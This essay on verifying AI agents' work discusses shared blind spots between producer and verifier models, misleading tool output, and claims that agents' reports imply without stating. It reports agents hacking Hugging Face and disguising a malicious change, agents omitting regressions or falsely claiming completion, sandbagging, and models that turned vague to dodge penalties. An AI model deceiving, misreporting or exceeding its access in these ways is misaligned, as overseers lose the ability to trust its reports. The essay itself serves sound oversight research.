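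Nine judge models then marked other models' answers as right or wrong without seeing the answer key. Researchers already knew about *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models similar to themselves, even after allowing for how accurate those models are. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. A judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as right, which can explain the effect without favouritism.

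Those models are old, and the judges could rely only on their own knowledge. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tests 15 newer open-weight models, though still on short true-or-false claims rather than agents' work. On average, 13.3% of the false claims were accepted by both models in a pair. In the worst comparison, 37% of the claims that both accepted were false.

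The paper also describes a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Both models judge a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in ten pairs out of 100, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The method proves that they share at least six errors. It misses the other four, in which at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. This is a serious gap because a well-trained verifier rarely contradicts itself.

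### The same misleading evidence

Two agents can also share an error because they read the same faulty source. *Who Verifies the Tools?* studied this in a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. The archive had 4,772 documents from 1920, but when an agent asked for them, the search tool returned at most 20 and printed "Found 20 document(s)". Another tool reported that it had searched the full text of a document after reading only the first million characters. Each tool worked, but its output left out a limit the agent needed to know about.

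The experiment kept the tools' results fixed and changed only the wording of their output. With the original wording, agents made unsupported claims in 62% to 100% of their answers, depending on the kind of omission. When the output included how much the tool had searched, whether it had cut the list short and which values were estimates, those rates fell to between 0% and 20%. The revised output sometimes also included instructions about what not to say, so it isn't clear how much the added facts helped by themselves.

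Verifiers depended just as much on the wording of the tool output. Three verifiers each judged 30 false answers about search limits, totals and estimates. They accepted the answers all 90 times when they saw the original tool output, and rejected them all 90 times when they saw the repaired output. In a further test, each verifier came from a different company than the agent it was judging, and the verifiers still accepted 92% to 95% of these kinds of false answers. Using a different model doesn't protect against misleading tool output. If a testing tool prints "15 passed" and drops the line about three skipped tests, any verifier that reads only that summary will be misled.

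What did work was extra evidence together with the right question:

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | Accepted 96% | Accepted 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | Accepted 98% | Accepted 0% |

All the answers in this table were false. The cases were a stress test built from known faults, so they don't show how often tools mislead agents in practice. The verifiers also couldn't run their own searches, though deployed verifiers often can.

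Clearer wording did not fix one kind of fault. Users asked for the number of a page scan, but the tool supplied only a document number. Even when the output labelled that number correctly, 94% of the answers contained a false claim, because agents gave the document number, or sometimes part of an archive link, as the scan number. The paper recommends a program that rejects numbers of the wrong type.

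### Taking over the producer's view

A verifier that reads a long trace sees events largely as the producer described them. METR, an organization that tests AI models, encountered this problem when it investigated how a group of OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It had about 1,300 transcripts, each too long for its three investigators to read in full. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed trees of other agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

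Some of the errors were ordinary. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. But METR also found that the analysis agents often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent never clearly described this as deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

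It is unclear whether a shared model caused this. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, but nearly all the rest ran a different OpenAI model, and METR doesn't report a comparison with analysis agents from another company. Reading a transcript written from the culprit's point of view might have had the same effect on any model. Better instructions helped somewhat. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), which tests AI auditors on transcripts that people have labelled, also treats bias towards models from the same company as an open question. In its first results, the best auditors caught nearly all attempts to cheat on a task and about 80% of cases of deliberate underperformance, with 5% false alarms.

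### Reading each other's opinions

Verifiers can lose what independence they have by reading one another's conclusions. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues in which eight models reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences, and nine AI adjudicators decided which to accept. For one paper that its conference had rejected, all nine adjudicators recommended acceptance when they read the AI reviews, but most recommended rejection when they read the human reviews instead.

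All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of the papers when they worked from AI reviews and on 5.8% when they worked from human ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI reviews, because the conferences had used those same human reviews to make their decisions. A conference's decision can also be wrong, so disagreeing with it isn't always an error.

Two other results are better evidence of shared blind spots. Together, the eight AI reviews of a paper failed to mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. An orchestrator therefore learns little when eight verifiers converge after a discussion, and it should collect their verdicts before they see each other's.

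Even separate opinions overlap a great deal. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading models, used as judges, supplied only about two votes' worth of independent information. Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. If every pair among n votes has the same correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent votes. For nine votes, this comes to two when ρ is about 0.44. With that correlation, a hundred votes would still be worth only 2.2.

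### Misreading the same task

When a task is ambiguous or rests on a false assumption, the producer and the verifier may both misread it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested whether coding models can catch such mistakes in each other's work. Ten models wrote implementations, some of them wrong because of a broken assumption. The paper paired each wrong implementation with a correct one written by the same model for the same request, and all ten models then reviewed both.

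None of the ten models was a useful check. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Each model judged both implementations correctly in only 4% to 19% of the pairs. The stricter models seem to have been more suspicious in general, but not much better at finding the fault.

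The reviewers were models from several companies, so using a different model would not have solved the problem. Some of them may have lacked information they needed, since the paper limits its conclusion to reviewers given the same information as in its test. If a user writes "empty file" to mean a file with only a header row, two agents can misread the request in the same way, and testing will not expose the mistake, but an agent can ask the user in one message.

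A stronger verifier can also share a misreading with a weaker one. In Sun and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna both rejected the correct video program.

### Does a different model help?

Gorbett and colleagues found that taking the verifier from another model family, as is usually advised, makes errors less correlated but hardly reduces the number of shared ones. They tested this with small classifiers that use each model's internal state to predict whether a claim is true. The correlation between errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families, compared with 0.36 for pairs within a family. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% within a family to 8.9% across families, and with another kind of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

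The reason is that shared errors depend on accuracy as well as on correlation. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities a and b, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

a·b + ρ·√(a(1 − a)·b(1 − b)).

Suppose the producer's model accepts 20% of false claims, and so does a verifier from the same family. If the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. An equally accurate verifier from another family, with ρ = 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. But if the new verifier accepts 27% of false claims, both accept 10.0%, slightly more than with the same-family verifier. Among the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the rate ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing an accurate verifier matters much more than choosing an unrelated one.

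Other research is more favourable to mixing models. *Beyond Self-Checking* combined nine leading models on 1,369 very difficult exam questions. It found a correlation of 0.54 between models from different families and 0.77 within a family. It used this to give each model a verifier unlike itself. The combined system answered 52.2% of the questions correctly, 7.4 percentage points more than the best single model. However, choosing among the nine models' answers by confidence gave 4.5 of those points, so the remaining 2.9 are a better measure of what the checking added.

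*Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning* describes CARP, in which different language models form two teams. One team looks for support for a claim and the other tries to refute it. CARP first breaks the claim into simpler parts, plans how to check them and retrieves evidence. On two collections of factual claims, it was significantly more accurate than single agents and teams built on one model. But CARP also differs from those systems in its planning and two-sided debate, so this comparison doesn't show how much the mix of models contributed.

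Almost every test of this kind also fails to distinguish the effect of using a different model as reviewer from the effect of using a better one. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91% of a set of programming problems alone and GPT-5.5 solved 72%, so if Claude's review improves GPT-5.5's programs, that may be because Claude is better at these problems. The paper therefore also tests each model as a reviewer of its own work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* acknowledges that its comparison of reviewers can't separate independence from ability.

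Which model reviews which seems to matter too. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes research in which Claude reviewing Codex gave different results from Codex reviewing Claude, and some reviews led the producer to replace a right answer with a wrong one. It also cites Song's finding that a different model and a fresh session of the same model catch partly different sets of planted errors. Using both should therefore catch more errors than using either alone, but also raise more false alarms.

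A verifier from a different model family probably helps a little if it is at least as accurate as one from the producer's own family, but it doesn't guarantee independence. In Kadaboina's pilot, reviewers from three companies caught no more planted bugs than three Claude models did, and rejected more of the reference solutions.

### Different evidence, programs and people

Giving verifiers new evidence has much stronger experimental support than changing the model. In the tool-output study, verifiers accepted nearly all the false answers at first, but accepted none once they had the missing facts and a direct question. No change of model in any of these experiments had as large an effect.

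A program can also help because it does the same thing however hard the case is for a language model. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted five wrong numbers in research papers, each contradicting the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of them, yet the scores barely fell. The paper concludes that the reviewers can see the errors, but a reviewer may repeat a number in its summary without noticing that it is wrong. Either way, a program that recalculates the number from the data would find the discrepancy. The matching program that checked AI-written papers removed nearly all the wrong numbers that Claude Opus 5.5 had approved, but it also removed many correct ones.

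A program inherits the blind spots of whoever wrote it. If the producer's model also writes the verifier's tests, it may overlook the same case twice, such as an empty table. Generating random tables is safer, because one may be empty even if nobody thought to test that case. A formal proof covers every input, but the statement it proves may still be based on a misreading of the task.

People know things that neither agent does, especially what the user wanted. METR's experienced investigators thought, though they did not measure this, that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their analysis agents' errors. But nobody had that much time, and the investigation would have been impossible without the agents.

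People are also not necessarily better at checking. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews of journal articles better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons with opposite results. This doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues' finding that AI reviews omit many weaknesses that people notice, since a review can be better overall and still miss things. A person who reads the work after an AI verifier is most useful for finding the kinds of errors it misses. People share blind spots with each other too, as the 27 programs showed, and language models have learned from what people write.

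### Why the same model can still be worth using

Shared blind spots make a verifier less useful, but seldom useless. In the example at the start, the verifier misses nearly half of the producer's errors but still cuts the rate of wrong results from 10.5% to 5.0%. If it also rejects 10% of correct work, then out of 1,000 tasks it flags about 55 real errors and 90 correct results, so 38% of its flags are right. That is well above the 21% at which checking flags began to save time in the earlier calculation.

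A second copy of the producer's model can still find errors the first copy made if it starts with a fresh context, works out the requirements from the task and tries unusual inputs. Its job is different from the producer's, since it's easier to notice that an empty file crashed the export than to foresee it. Zhang and colleagues found that telling coding models to verify their own work raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench by an average of 1.2 or 3.3 percentage points, depending on where the instruction appeared. Review by a separate critic helped more. The same Qwen model reviewed all seven producers, two of which were also Qwen models. The critic could inspect the files and run its own checks, so its advantage didn't come only from being a separate agent.

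The producer's own model is often the most accurate one available, and by the formula for two models, its accuracy can outweigh the higher correlation between its errors and the producer's. It makes sense to use that model as the verifier for routine work, and to pay for other evidence or a human reviewer where a mistake would be hard to undo.

The orchestrator has to estimate how many errors will go undetected from the verifier's performance on the producer's real errors. If it multiplies the two average error rates in the example, it will expect 13 undetected errors in 1,000 tasks, but there will be 50.

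## Claims that are implied and never stated

An orchestrator that reads "Fixed. All 15 tests pass." will probably treat four unstated claims as true: that one of the tests exports an empty file, that the producer didn't weaken a test to make it pass, that nothing else in the program broke, and that the code that passed is the code that will ship. All four can be false even if all 15 tests passed.

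Implied claims like these mislead people in practice. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running an older version, and the new build hadn't started. A verifier that checked only the service's health would have accepted that part of the report.

### Four kinds of implied claim

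A *presupposition* is something a speaker takes for granted when making a statement. In an example from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, someone who says "The king of France is wise" takes it for granted that France has a king. Denying the statement doesn't remove the presupposition, since "The king of France is not wise" also assumes that France has a king. Similarly, a reader of either "All 15 tests pass" or "Not all 15 tests pass" would assume that the tests ran on the current code.

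A *conversational implicature* is something a listener infers by assuming the speaker is cooperative. Paul Grice, who introduced the term, argued that people expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the conversation needs. If a producer mentions fifteen passing tests right after "Fixed", a cooperative reader infers that the tests are relevant to the fix. Unlike a logical consequence, an implicature can be cancelled without contradiction, as in "All 15 tests pass, but none of them uses an empty file."

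An *omission* misleads when a reader takes silence to mean that there is nothing to report. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan distinguished deception by omission from deception by commission in 1977, and *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to language models. For example, in *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash left four regressions out of its final report, although its own development record listed them.

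Most omissions are harmless, so *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) counts withholding information as deceptive only if there is evidence of an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression. A verifier can check whether the missing fact would have changed what the orchestrator did next, without having to establish such an attempt.

Finally, an agent can act on an *assumption* that it never states in its report. Michael Bratman pointed out that people often take something for granted when deciding what to do, whether or not they fully believe it. An agent that deletes an old file, for example, takes for granted that nothing still needs it.

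Here is how the four kinds apply to the export function, supposing that the producer also deleted a helper file:

| Implied claim | Kind | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The tests ran on the code that will ship | Presupposition | The tests loaded last week's build |
| One of the tests exports an empty file | Conversational implicature | Every test uses a file with rows |
| No test became weaker, and nothing else broke | Omission | The producer relaxed a test, or another export format now crashes |
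| Nothing needs the deleted file | Assumption behind an action | A nightly job reads it |

The boundaries aren't sharp. For example, "nothing else broke" also fits Grice's account, because a cooperative speaker would mention a breakage. Grice's theory depends on what a speaker intends, which is hard to establish for a language model. Shi and colleagues instead define deception by its effect, as output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs, and the same approach works for a verifier.

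### Why checking stated claims misses them

A verification loop that starts by extracting claims from a report misses those the report only implies. The extractor finds no sentence stating the claim, so the compiler writes no requirement for it and nobody collects evidence. The *Pramana* format (Kadaboina, 2026) depends even more on the agent making the claims, which has to declare each claim and its type before anyone can check it.

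Verification can make an implied claim more convincing. An orchestrator that sees a receipt for "All 15 tests pass" may become more confident that the tests cover empty files, although the verifier didn't check whether they do.

Reports also leave out most of what the agents did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares coding agents' final messages with logs of their actions in SWE-chat, the collection of real sessions that Yang and colleagues used. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

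The one-in-eleven figure exaggerates the problem, because each claim could match at most one action. "I read all the export code" would match only one action even if the agent had opened thirty files. The figure also compares a session's last message with everything the agent did in that session, though earlier messages may have described earlier work. Users also don't need to know about every file an agent opened.

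More worryingly, reports resembled the agent's stated plan more closely as the work departed from that plan. If a producer plans to test an empty file and then skips the test, a reader who remembers the plan may well conclude from the report that the producer ran it.

Research has paid little attention to this kind of error. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks related to deception by language models. All 50 test for fabricated content, but only nine test for omission. Three touch on true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implicature, and none makes them its main subject. The paper convincingly attributes this gap to the judgments such tests require. Someone has to specify what the model should have mentioned to test for omission, and judge what a reader would infer to test for misleading truths.

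### How penalties can reward vague reports

Suppose an orchestrator penalizes a producer for every unsupported claim and doesn't reward supported ones. The safest report is then an empty one, and the next safest is something like "I made improvements to the export function." A verifier can find almost nothing to refute in that sentence, but a reader who knows the export function was crashing may still infer that the crash is fixed.

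The incentive is easy to calculate. If a supported claim earns b points, an unsupported one costs c points, and a claim has probability p of turning out to be supported, then including it raises the expected score only if

p·b − (1 − p)·c > 0, or equivalently p > c / (b + c).

With b = 1 and c = 3, the producer gains by including any claim it rates more than 75% likely to be supported. With b = 0, it never gains by including a claim.

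*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that learned during training to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a small Llama model with five methods meant to make answers more factual. After training with one of them, FAITH, the model's biographies contained an average of 0.4 claims supported by web sources, down from 12.0 before training. Yet FAITH had the highest share of supported claims of all the methods.

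FAITH is an extreme case because its training data consists of short answers to short questions, but it shows why the share of supported claims is a poor measure by itself.

A producer can also raise that share by adding true statements that don't matter. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that a reward for supported claims encouraged general statements with little relevance to the question. Adding a reward for relevance largely fixed this in its tests. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced the method with a tenth of the training, 36% of its biographies still contained supported but irrelevant claims. Other methods that wrote long answers had similar rates, so the reward may have failed to prevent the padding rather than caused it. In a work report, the padding might be an easily verified list of files the producer opened.

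Yang and colleagues suggest that a better test of a scoring system would compare an overstated, an accurate and an over-hedged report of the same work. All three should get the same credit for the task, but the accurate report should get the best score for reporting. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places but had missed one. An accurate correction would keep the claim about the other six and point out the missing one. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the work that was done.

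Rules for missing evidence can also reward a producer for leaving out bad evidence. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, ranks each claim as failed, unproven or proven. A claim with bad evidence fails, while one with no evidence is usually ranked higher, as unproven. PCM removes this advantage for visibly malformed claims, which fail with or without evidence. An example is a claim based on a test command that reports success even when tests fail. For other claims, the orchestrator has to remove the advantage by not accepting unproven claims.

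### Two ways to treat hedged wording

*claimproof*, which stops an agent from ending its turn on an unsupported "done", deliberately lets hedged wording pass because, according to its page, admitting uncertainty is honest and punishing it would teach agents to be vague. *verifier*, a set of instructions for a verifier agent, instead tells the agent to reject work immediately if the report contains words like "should", "probably" or "seems to", because they suggest that nobody checked.

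A gate that passes hedged wording could let through the report from the agent that tested a plugin against a mock client. That agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally", but the plugin then hung. The opposite rule, which rejects hedged wording, would block "The export should also work on Windows, but I couldn't test it there", which is accurate and useful. The producer could satisfy that rule by deleting the sentence, and the orchestrator might then assume that the export works on Windows.

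Some evidence supports trusting an agent's admission that it fell short. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. This is partly because an admission of failure is harder to contradict than a claim of success.

The best policy is probably to let a producer hedge but record the hedged claim as "not verified". The producer then loses nothing by being honest, and the orchestrator doesn't mistake a guess for a result. The producer should also say what is uncertain, since a verifier can't tell what to check from "This should mostly work".

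### What claim extraction measures

Researchers who work on claim extraction study how much of a text's stated content an extractor recovers. Metropolitansky and Larson's *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) presents Claimify, one of the more careful methods. Claimify keeps the sentences that contain something verifiable, resolves ambiguous wording and then splits each sentence into claims.

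One paper measures an extractor's coverage by breaking each sentence into *elements*, separate pieces of information. For example, "The elegant new export handles empty files and blank lines" has three: the export is elegant, it handles empty files, and it handles blank lines. A good extractor captures the last two and leaves out the first, which nobody can verify. An extractor that produces only "The export handles unusual files" has found a claim but missed both verifiable elements.

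Claimify treated 87.9% of elements correctly on answers from Microsoft Copilot, compared with 76.9% for the best rival. It captured 87.6% of the verifiable elements. The test covered only the 81% of sentences whose automatic labels agreed with human ones, and these may have been easier than the rest.

An extractor that covered every element would still miss most implied claims. Metropolitansky and Larson require each extracted claim to follow from the text and its context. An implicature doesn't meet this condition because the speaker can cancel it, so it can be false even when the text is true. Claimify adds some unstated context in square brackets, but only to make a stated claim understandable on its own.

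Claimify also drops a sentence when the context doesn't make its meaning clear, even if part of the sentence is clear. This affected at most 5.4% of sentences in its tests. Dropping such sentences is sensible for fact-checking, but in a verification loop it would give producers another reason to be vague. The verifier should instead ask the producer what the sentence means.

*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports even better extraction in a narrower setting. Its agents play a game in which most players try to identify a hidden impostor, and the game's log records where everyone was. GPT-5.5 extracts five types of claim from what the players say, such as "I was in the storage room" or "I saw Bob there", and a program checks them against the log. A person found 223 claims in 20 statements, and GPT-5.5 had extracted 220 of them. In a separate sample of 200 extracted claims, 199 were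 both faithful to the player's words and correctly judged.

These figures are hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the extractor, the same kind of game yielded 71.6 claims on average instead of 60.4. Claude may have split claims more finely or extracted some that weren't there, or the 20 statements may have been unusually easy. Either way, the 98.7% depends on what counts as one claim.

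Yuan and colleagues state that QUACK isn't meant to judge "the full pragmatic content" of dialogue. Suppose a player says, "Funny, I saw Bob near the storage room just before we found the body." QUACK can check whether the sighting is true. But the other players will also hear an accusation, which the extractor may not count because the player never made it openly.

*DEER*, a benchmark for research reports by Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), deals with claims that have no citation of their own. It sorts claims into six types, A to F. It checks types A to C against sources and leaves out D to F, which include statements about the report's structure and claims with no source. Four of the types look like this:

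| Type | Example | Where DEER looks for support |
|---|---|---|
| A | "The specification recommends a header row", with a citation | The cited source |
| B | "This lets other programs identify the columns", in the next sentence | The source cited in the sentence before |
| C | "Files without one are harder to import", in the next paragraph | The same source |
| F | "The new export never loses data", with no source anywhere | Nowhere |

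DEER uses a language model to find the earlier sentences that a claim depends on, then collects their citations. A verifier checks whether any of the cited sources supports the claim. An irrelevant extra sentence does little harm, because its source won't support the claim, but if the model misses the right sentence, a well-supported claim will look unsupported.

In the configuration Han and colleagues chose, the extractor found 91% of the claims that experts had marked. Sorting the claims was harder, with an F1 of 0.68 for the six types and 0.79 for whether a claim is checkable. The later comparison of claims with sources scored 0.87, but a claim that the model wrongly puts in types D to F never reaches that comparison.

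In DEER's types B and C, the writer states the claim but leaves the citation implicit. The sentence about never losing data is also a problem. DEER has no source to compare it with, but in a work report that sentence most needs evidence.

### Checking the task and the changes

A verifier can address this most directly by working out the requirements from the task and checking them whatever the report contains. Get Shit Done's *Verifier Agent* tells a verifier to ignore the producer's summary and ask what must be true for the goal to be met, what files must exist for that, and how they must connect. The verifier can then notice, for example, that a supposedly finished "chat component" is only a placeholder.

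For the export function, this approach catches the missing support for empty files even if the producer never mentions them. It misses anything the task leaves out, such as whether the other formats still work. *verifier* partly addresses this by also requiring a check of related features.

More thorough checks take longer. Get Shit Done keeps its checks fast by searching the files instead of running the program. A search could confirm that the export function exists and that other code calls it, but the verifier would have to run the program to see whether the function works.

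Another remedy is to compare the final state with the starting state. Flavio Copes' *Verify the result*, a lesson for developers, recommends reading the list of changed files and the changes themselves, and looking for new dependencies, reformatted code and refactoring that nobody requested. This catches a weakened test or a deleted file even if the report mentions neither. But it can't reveal that no test ever covered empty files, because that was already true at the start. A reader may also see a one-line change to a shared function without realizing that it breaks another export format.

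For code under version control, recording the starting state takes almost no effort, and most of the work is reading the changes. Comparing states is harder for a live database, because other people's changes get mixed in with the producer's. A comparison also comes too late for actions that nobody can undo. In an example from *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a customer with two active orders asks to cancel one without making clear which. The agent asks instead of guessing, but it uses a default if nobody answers in time. For an irreversible action, the default should therefore be to do nothing.

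### Listing what nobody checked

Producers can also list what they did not check. Copes suggests ending every report with lines for what changed, the evidence, a test that should fail, the scope of the changes and what remains unverified. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) includes a field for unresolved items in the record that one agent hands to another. For the plugin that hung, Yang and colleagues would have preferred a report that the test with the mock client had succeeded and that startup in the real program had not yet been checked.

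A list of what the producer did not check corrects an implied claim before it misleads anyone, and it takes only a few lines. But it covers only the gaps the producer has identified. A producer that did not consider empty files can't list them as unchecked, and one that is trying to get its work accepted may keep the list short. A long standard list is no better, because readers will stop reading it. Yang and colleagues note that nobody has tested how reports in this form affect readers' decisions.

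A program can supply part of the list. *claimproof* has a tool that counts everything within a stated scope, such as every file in a folder, and reports how many items the agent examined, how many it skipped for a stated reason and how many remain. According to its page, one tool found 685,507 files on a system, while another opened 57,100 and presented the result as covering "every file".

If the program supports six export formats and the producer tested one, the tool would show that nobody had examined the other five. It can't show that there are only six. *claimproof* also keeps a list of the user's requests and checks any claim of "all done" against it, which catches requests that the agent forgot.

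### Asking what a reader would infer

The remaining remedy is to look for the false beliefs a report creates. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) checks a listener's beliefs during a conversation against the facts. In one of its examples, a donor came to believe false things about a charity because the model left out information. Counting false statements would have missed this, since the model could mislead the donor without making any.

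In a verification loop, one agent could read only the report and answer questions such as "Did a test export an empty file?" and "Did the producer change any tests?" Another agent would answer the same questions from the trace and the final state. If the first agent answers yes but the evidence shows that the answer is no, the report is misleading, even if every sentence in it is true.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich told the model reading their reports not to add actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. That makes sense for measuring what a report contains, but people do make this kind of inference, so a check for implied claims should allow it. *MCAIR* (2026) comes closer to such a check. Its annotators judged whether the agent's final report on a failed run claims or "strongly implies" that the task was complete.

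This is the only one of the four remedies that directly tests for implicatures and misleading omissions. It misses anything that nobody asks about, and presuppositions are especially easy to overlook because the reader takes them for granted too. Each question also requires extra model calls, and a suspicious reader will raise false alarms. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a report included the claim that installing a package had created a certain file. The file hadn't existed before, and installing the package normally creates it, so the annotators accepted the claim. Their automatic detector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

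### Why no list of implied claims is complete

A verifier could never finish listing everything a report implies. Metropolitansky and Larson note a similar problem with splitting claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" leads to "California has implemented a ban" and eventually to "California exists", with no natural place to stop. "Nothing else broke" is just as open-ended, since it covers every other feature, on every system and with every input. AI researchers have known a version of this problem since 1969 as the *frame problem*, the difficulty of specifying what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything.

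What a report implies also depends on who reads it and why. An orchestrator about to ship the export function will assume that the function is safe for real customers, while one that asked for a quick prototype won't. Leaving something out can also have opposite meanings. In Grice's example, a teacher recommending a philosophy student praises only the student's English and attendance, and readers conclude that the student is bad at philosophy. In a work report, not mentioning problems suggests that there were none.

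Each check also relies on further assumptions. Running the tests for the other formats assumes that those tests can fail. *claimproof* includes a tool that checks this by deliberately corrupting data. In one widely used sample project, 6 of 20 passing data tests did not detect any of the corruptions, but that result depends on whether the tool tried the right ones.

### Letting the stakes limit the search

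The orchestrator can keep the search manageable by starting from its next decision. It only needs to consider implied claims that would change the decision if they were false. Let p be the chance that such a claim is false, d the chance that a check would reveal this, H the harm that the check would then prevent, and C the cost of the check. The check is worthwhile if

p·d·H > C.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that something still needs the helper file the producer wants to delete, and that a search of the code would reveal this 80% of the time. If restoring the file from a backup would take five minutes, the search is worth about two seconds. If the file is the only copy and losing it would mean a hundred hours of work, the search is worth 48 minutes. The producer implies that nothing needs the file in both cases, but only the second case justifies much checking.

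These probabilities are guesses, so the orchestrator should use the formula mainly to rank checks. Copes gives similar advice without the arithmetic, saying that a typo needs a glance, while a change to payments or access control needs the full list of checks. Yang and colleagues also recommend matching the depth of checking to the decision. In one of their cases, an agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had been merged more than an hour before the fix existed. Anyone who relied on the merged version would have been using code without the fix.

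Checking the assumptions behind irreversible actions seems to take especially little work. Of the 355,942 actions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed, only 1,148 (0.3%) matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders or overwriting a project's shared history. An orchestrator could pause before each of these and have a verifier check the producer's unstated assumptions. The patterns cover only certain commands, though, so the orchestrator would need a separate rule for actions such as sending an email or making a payment.
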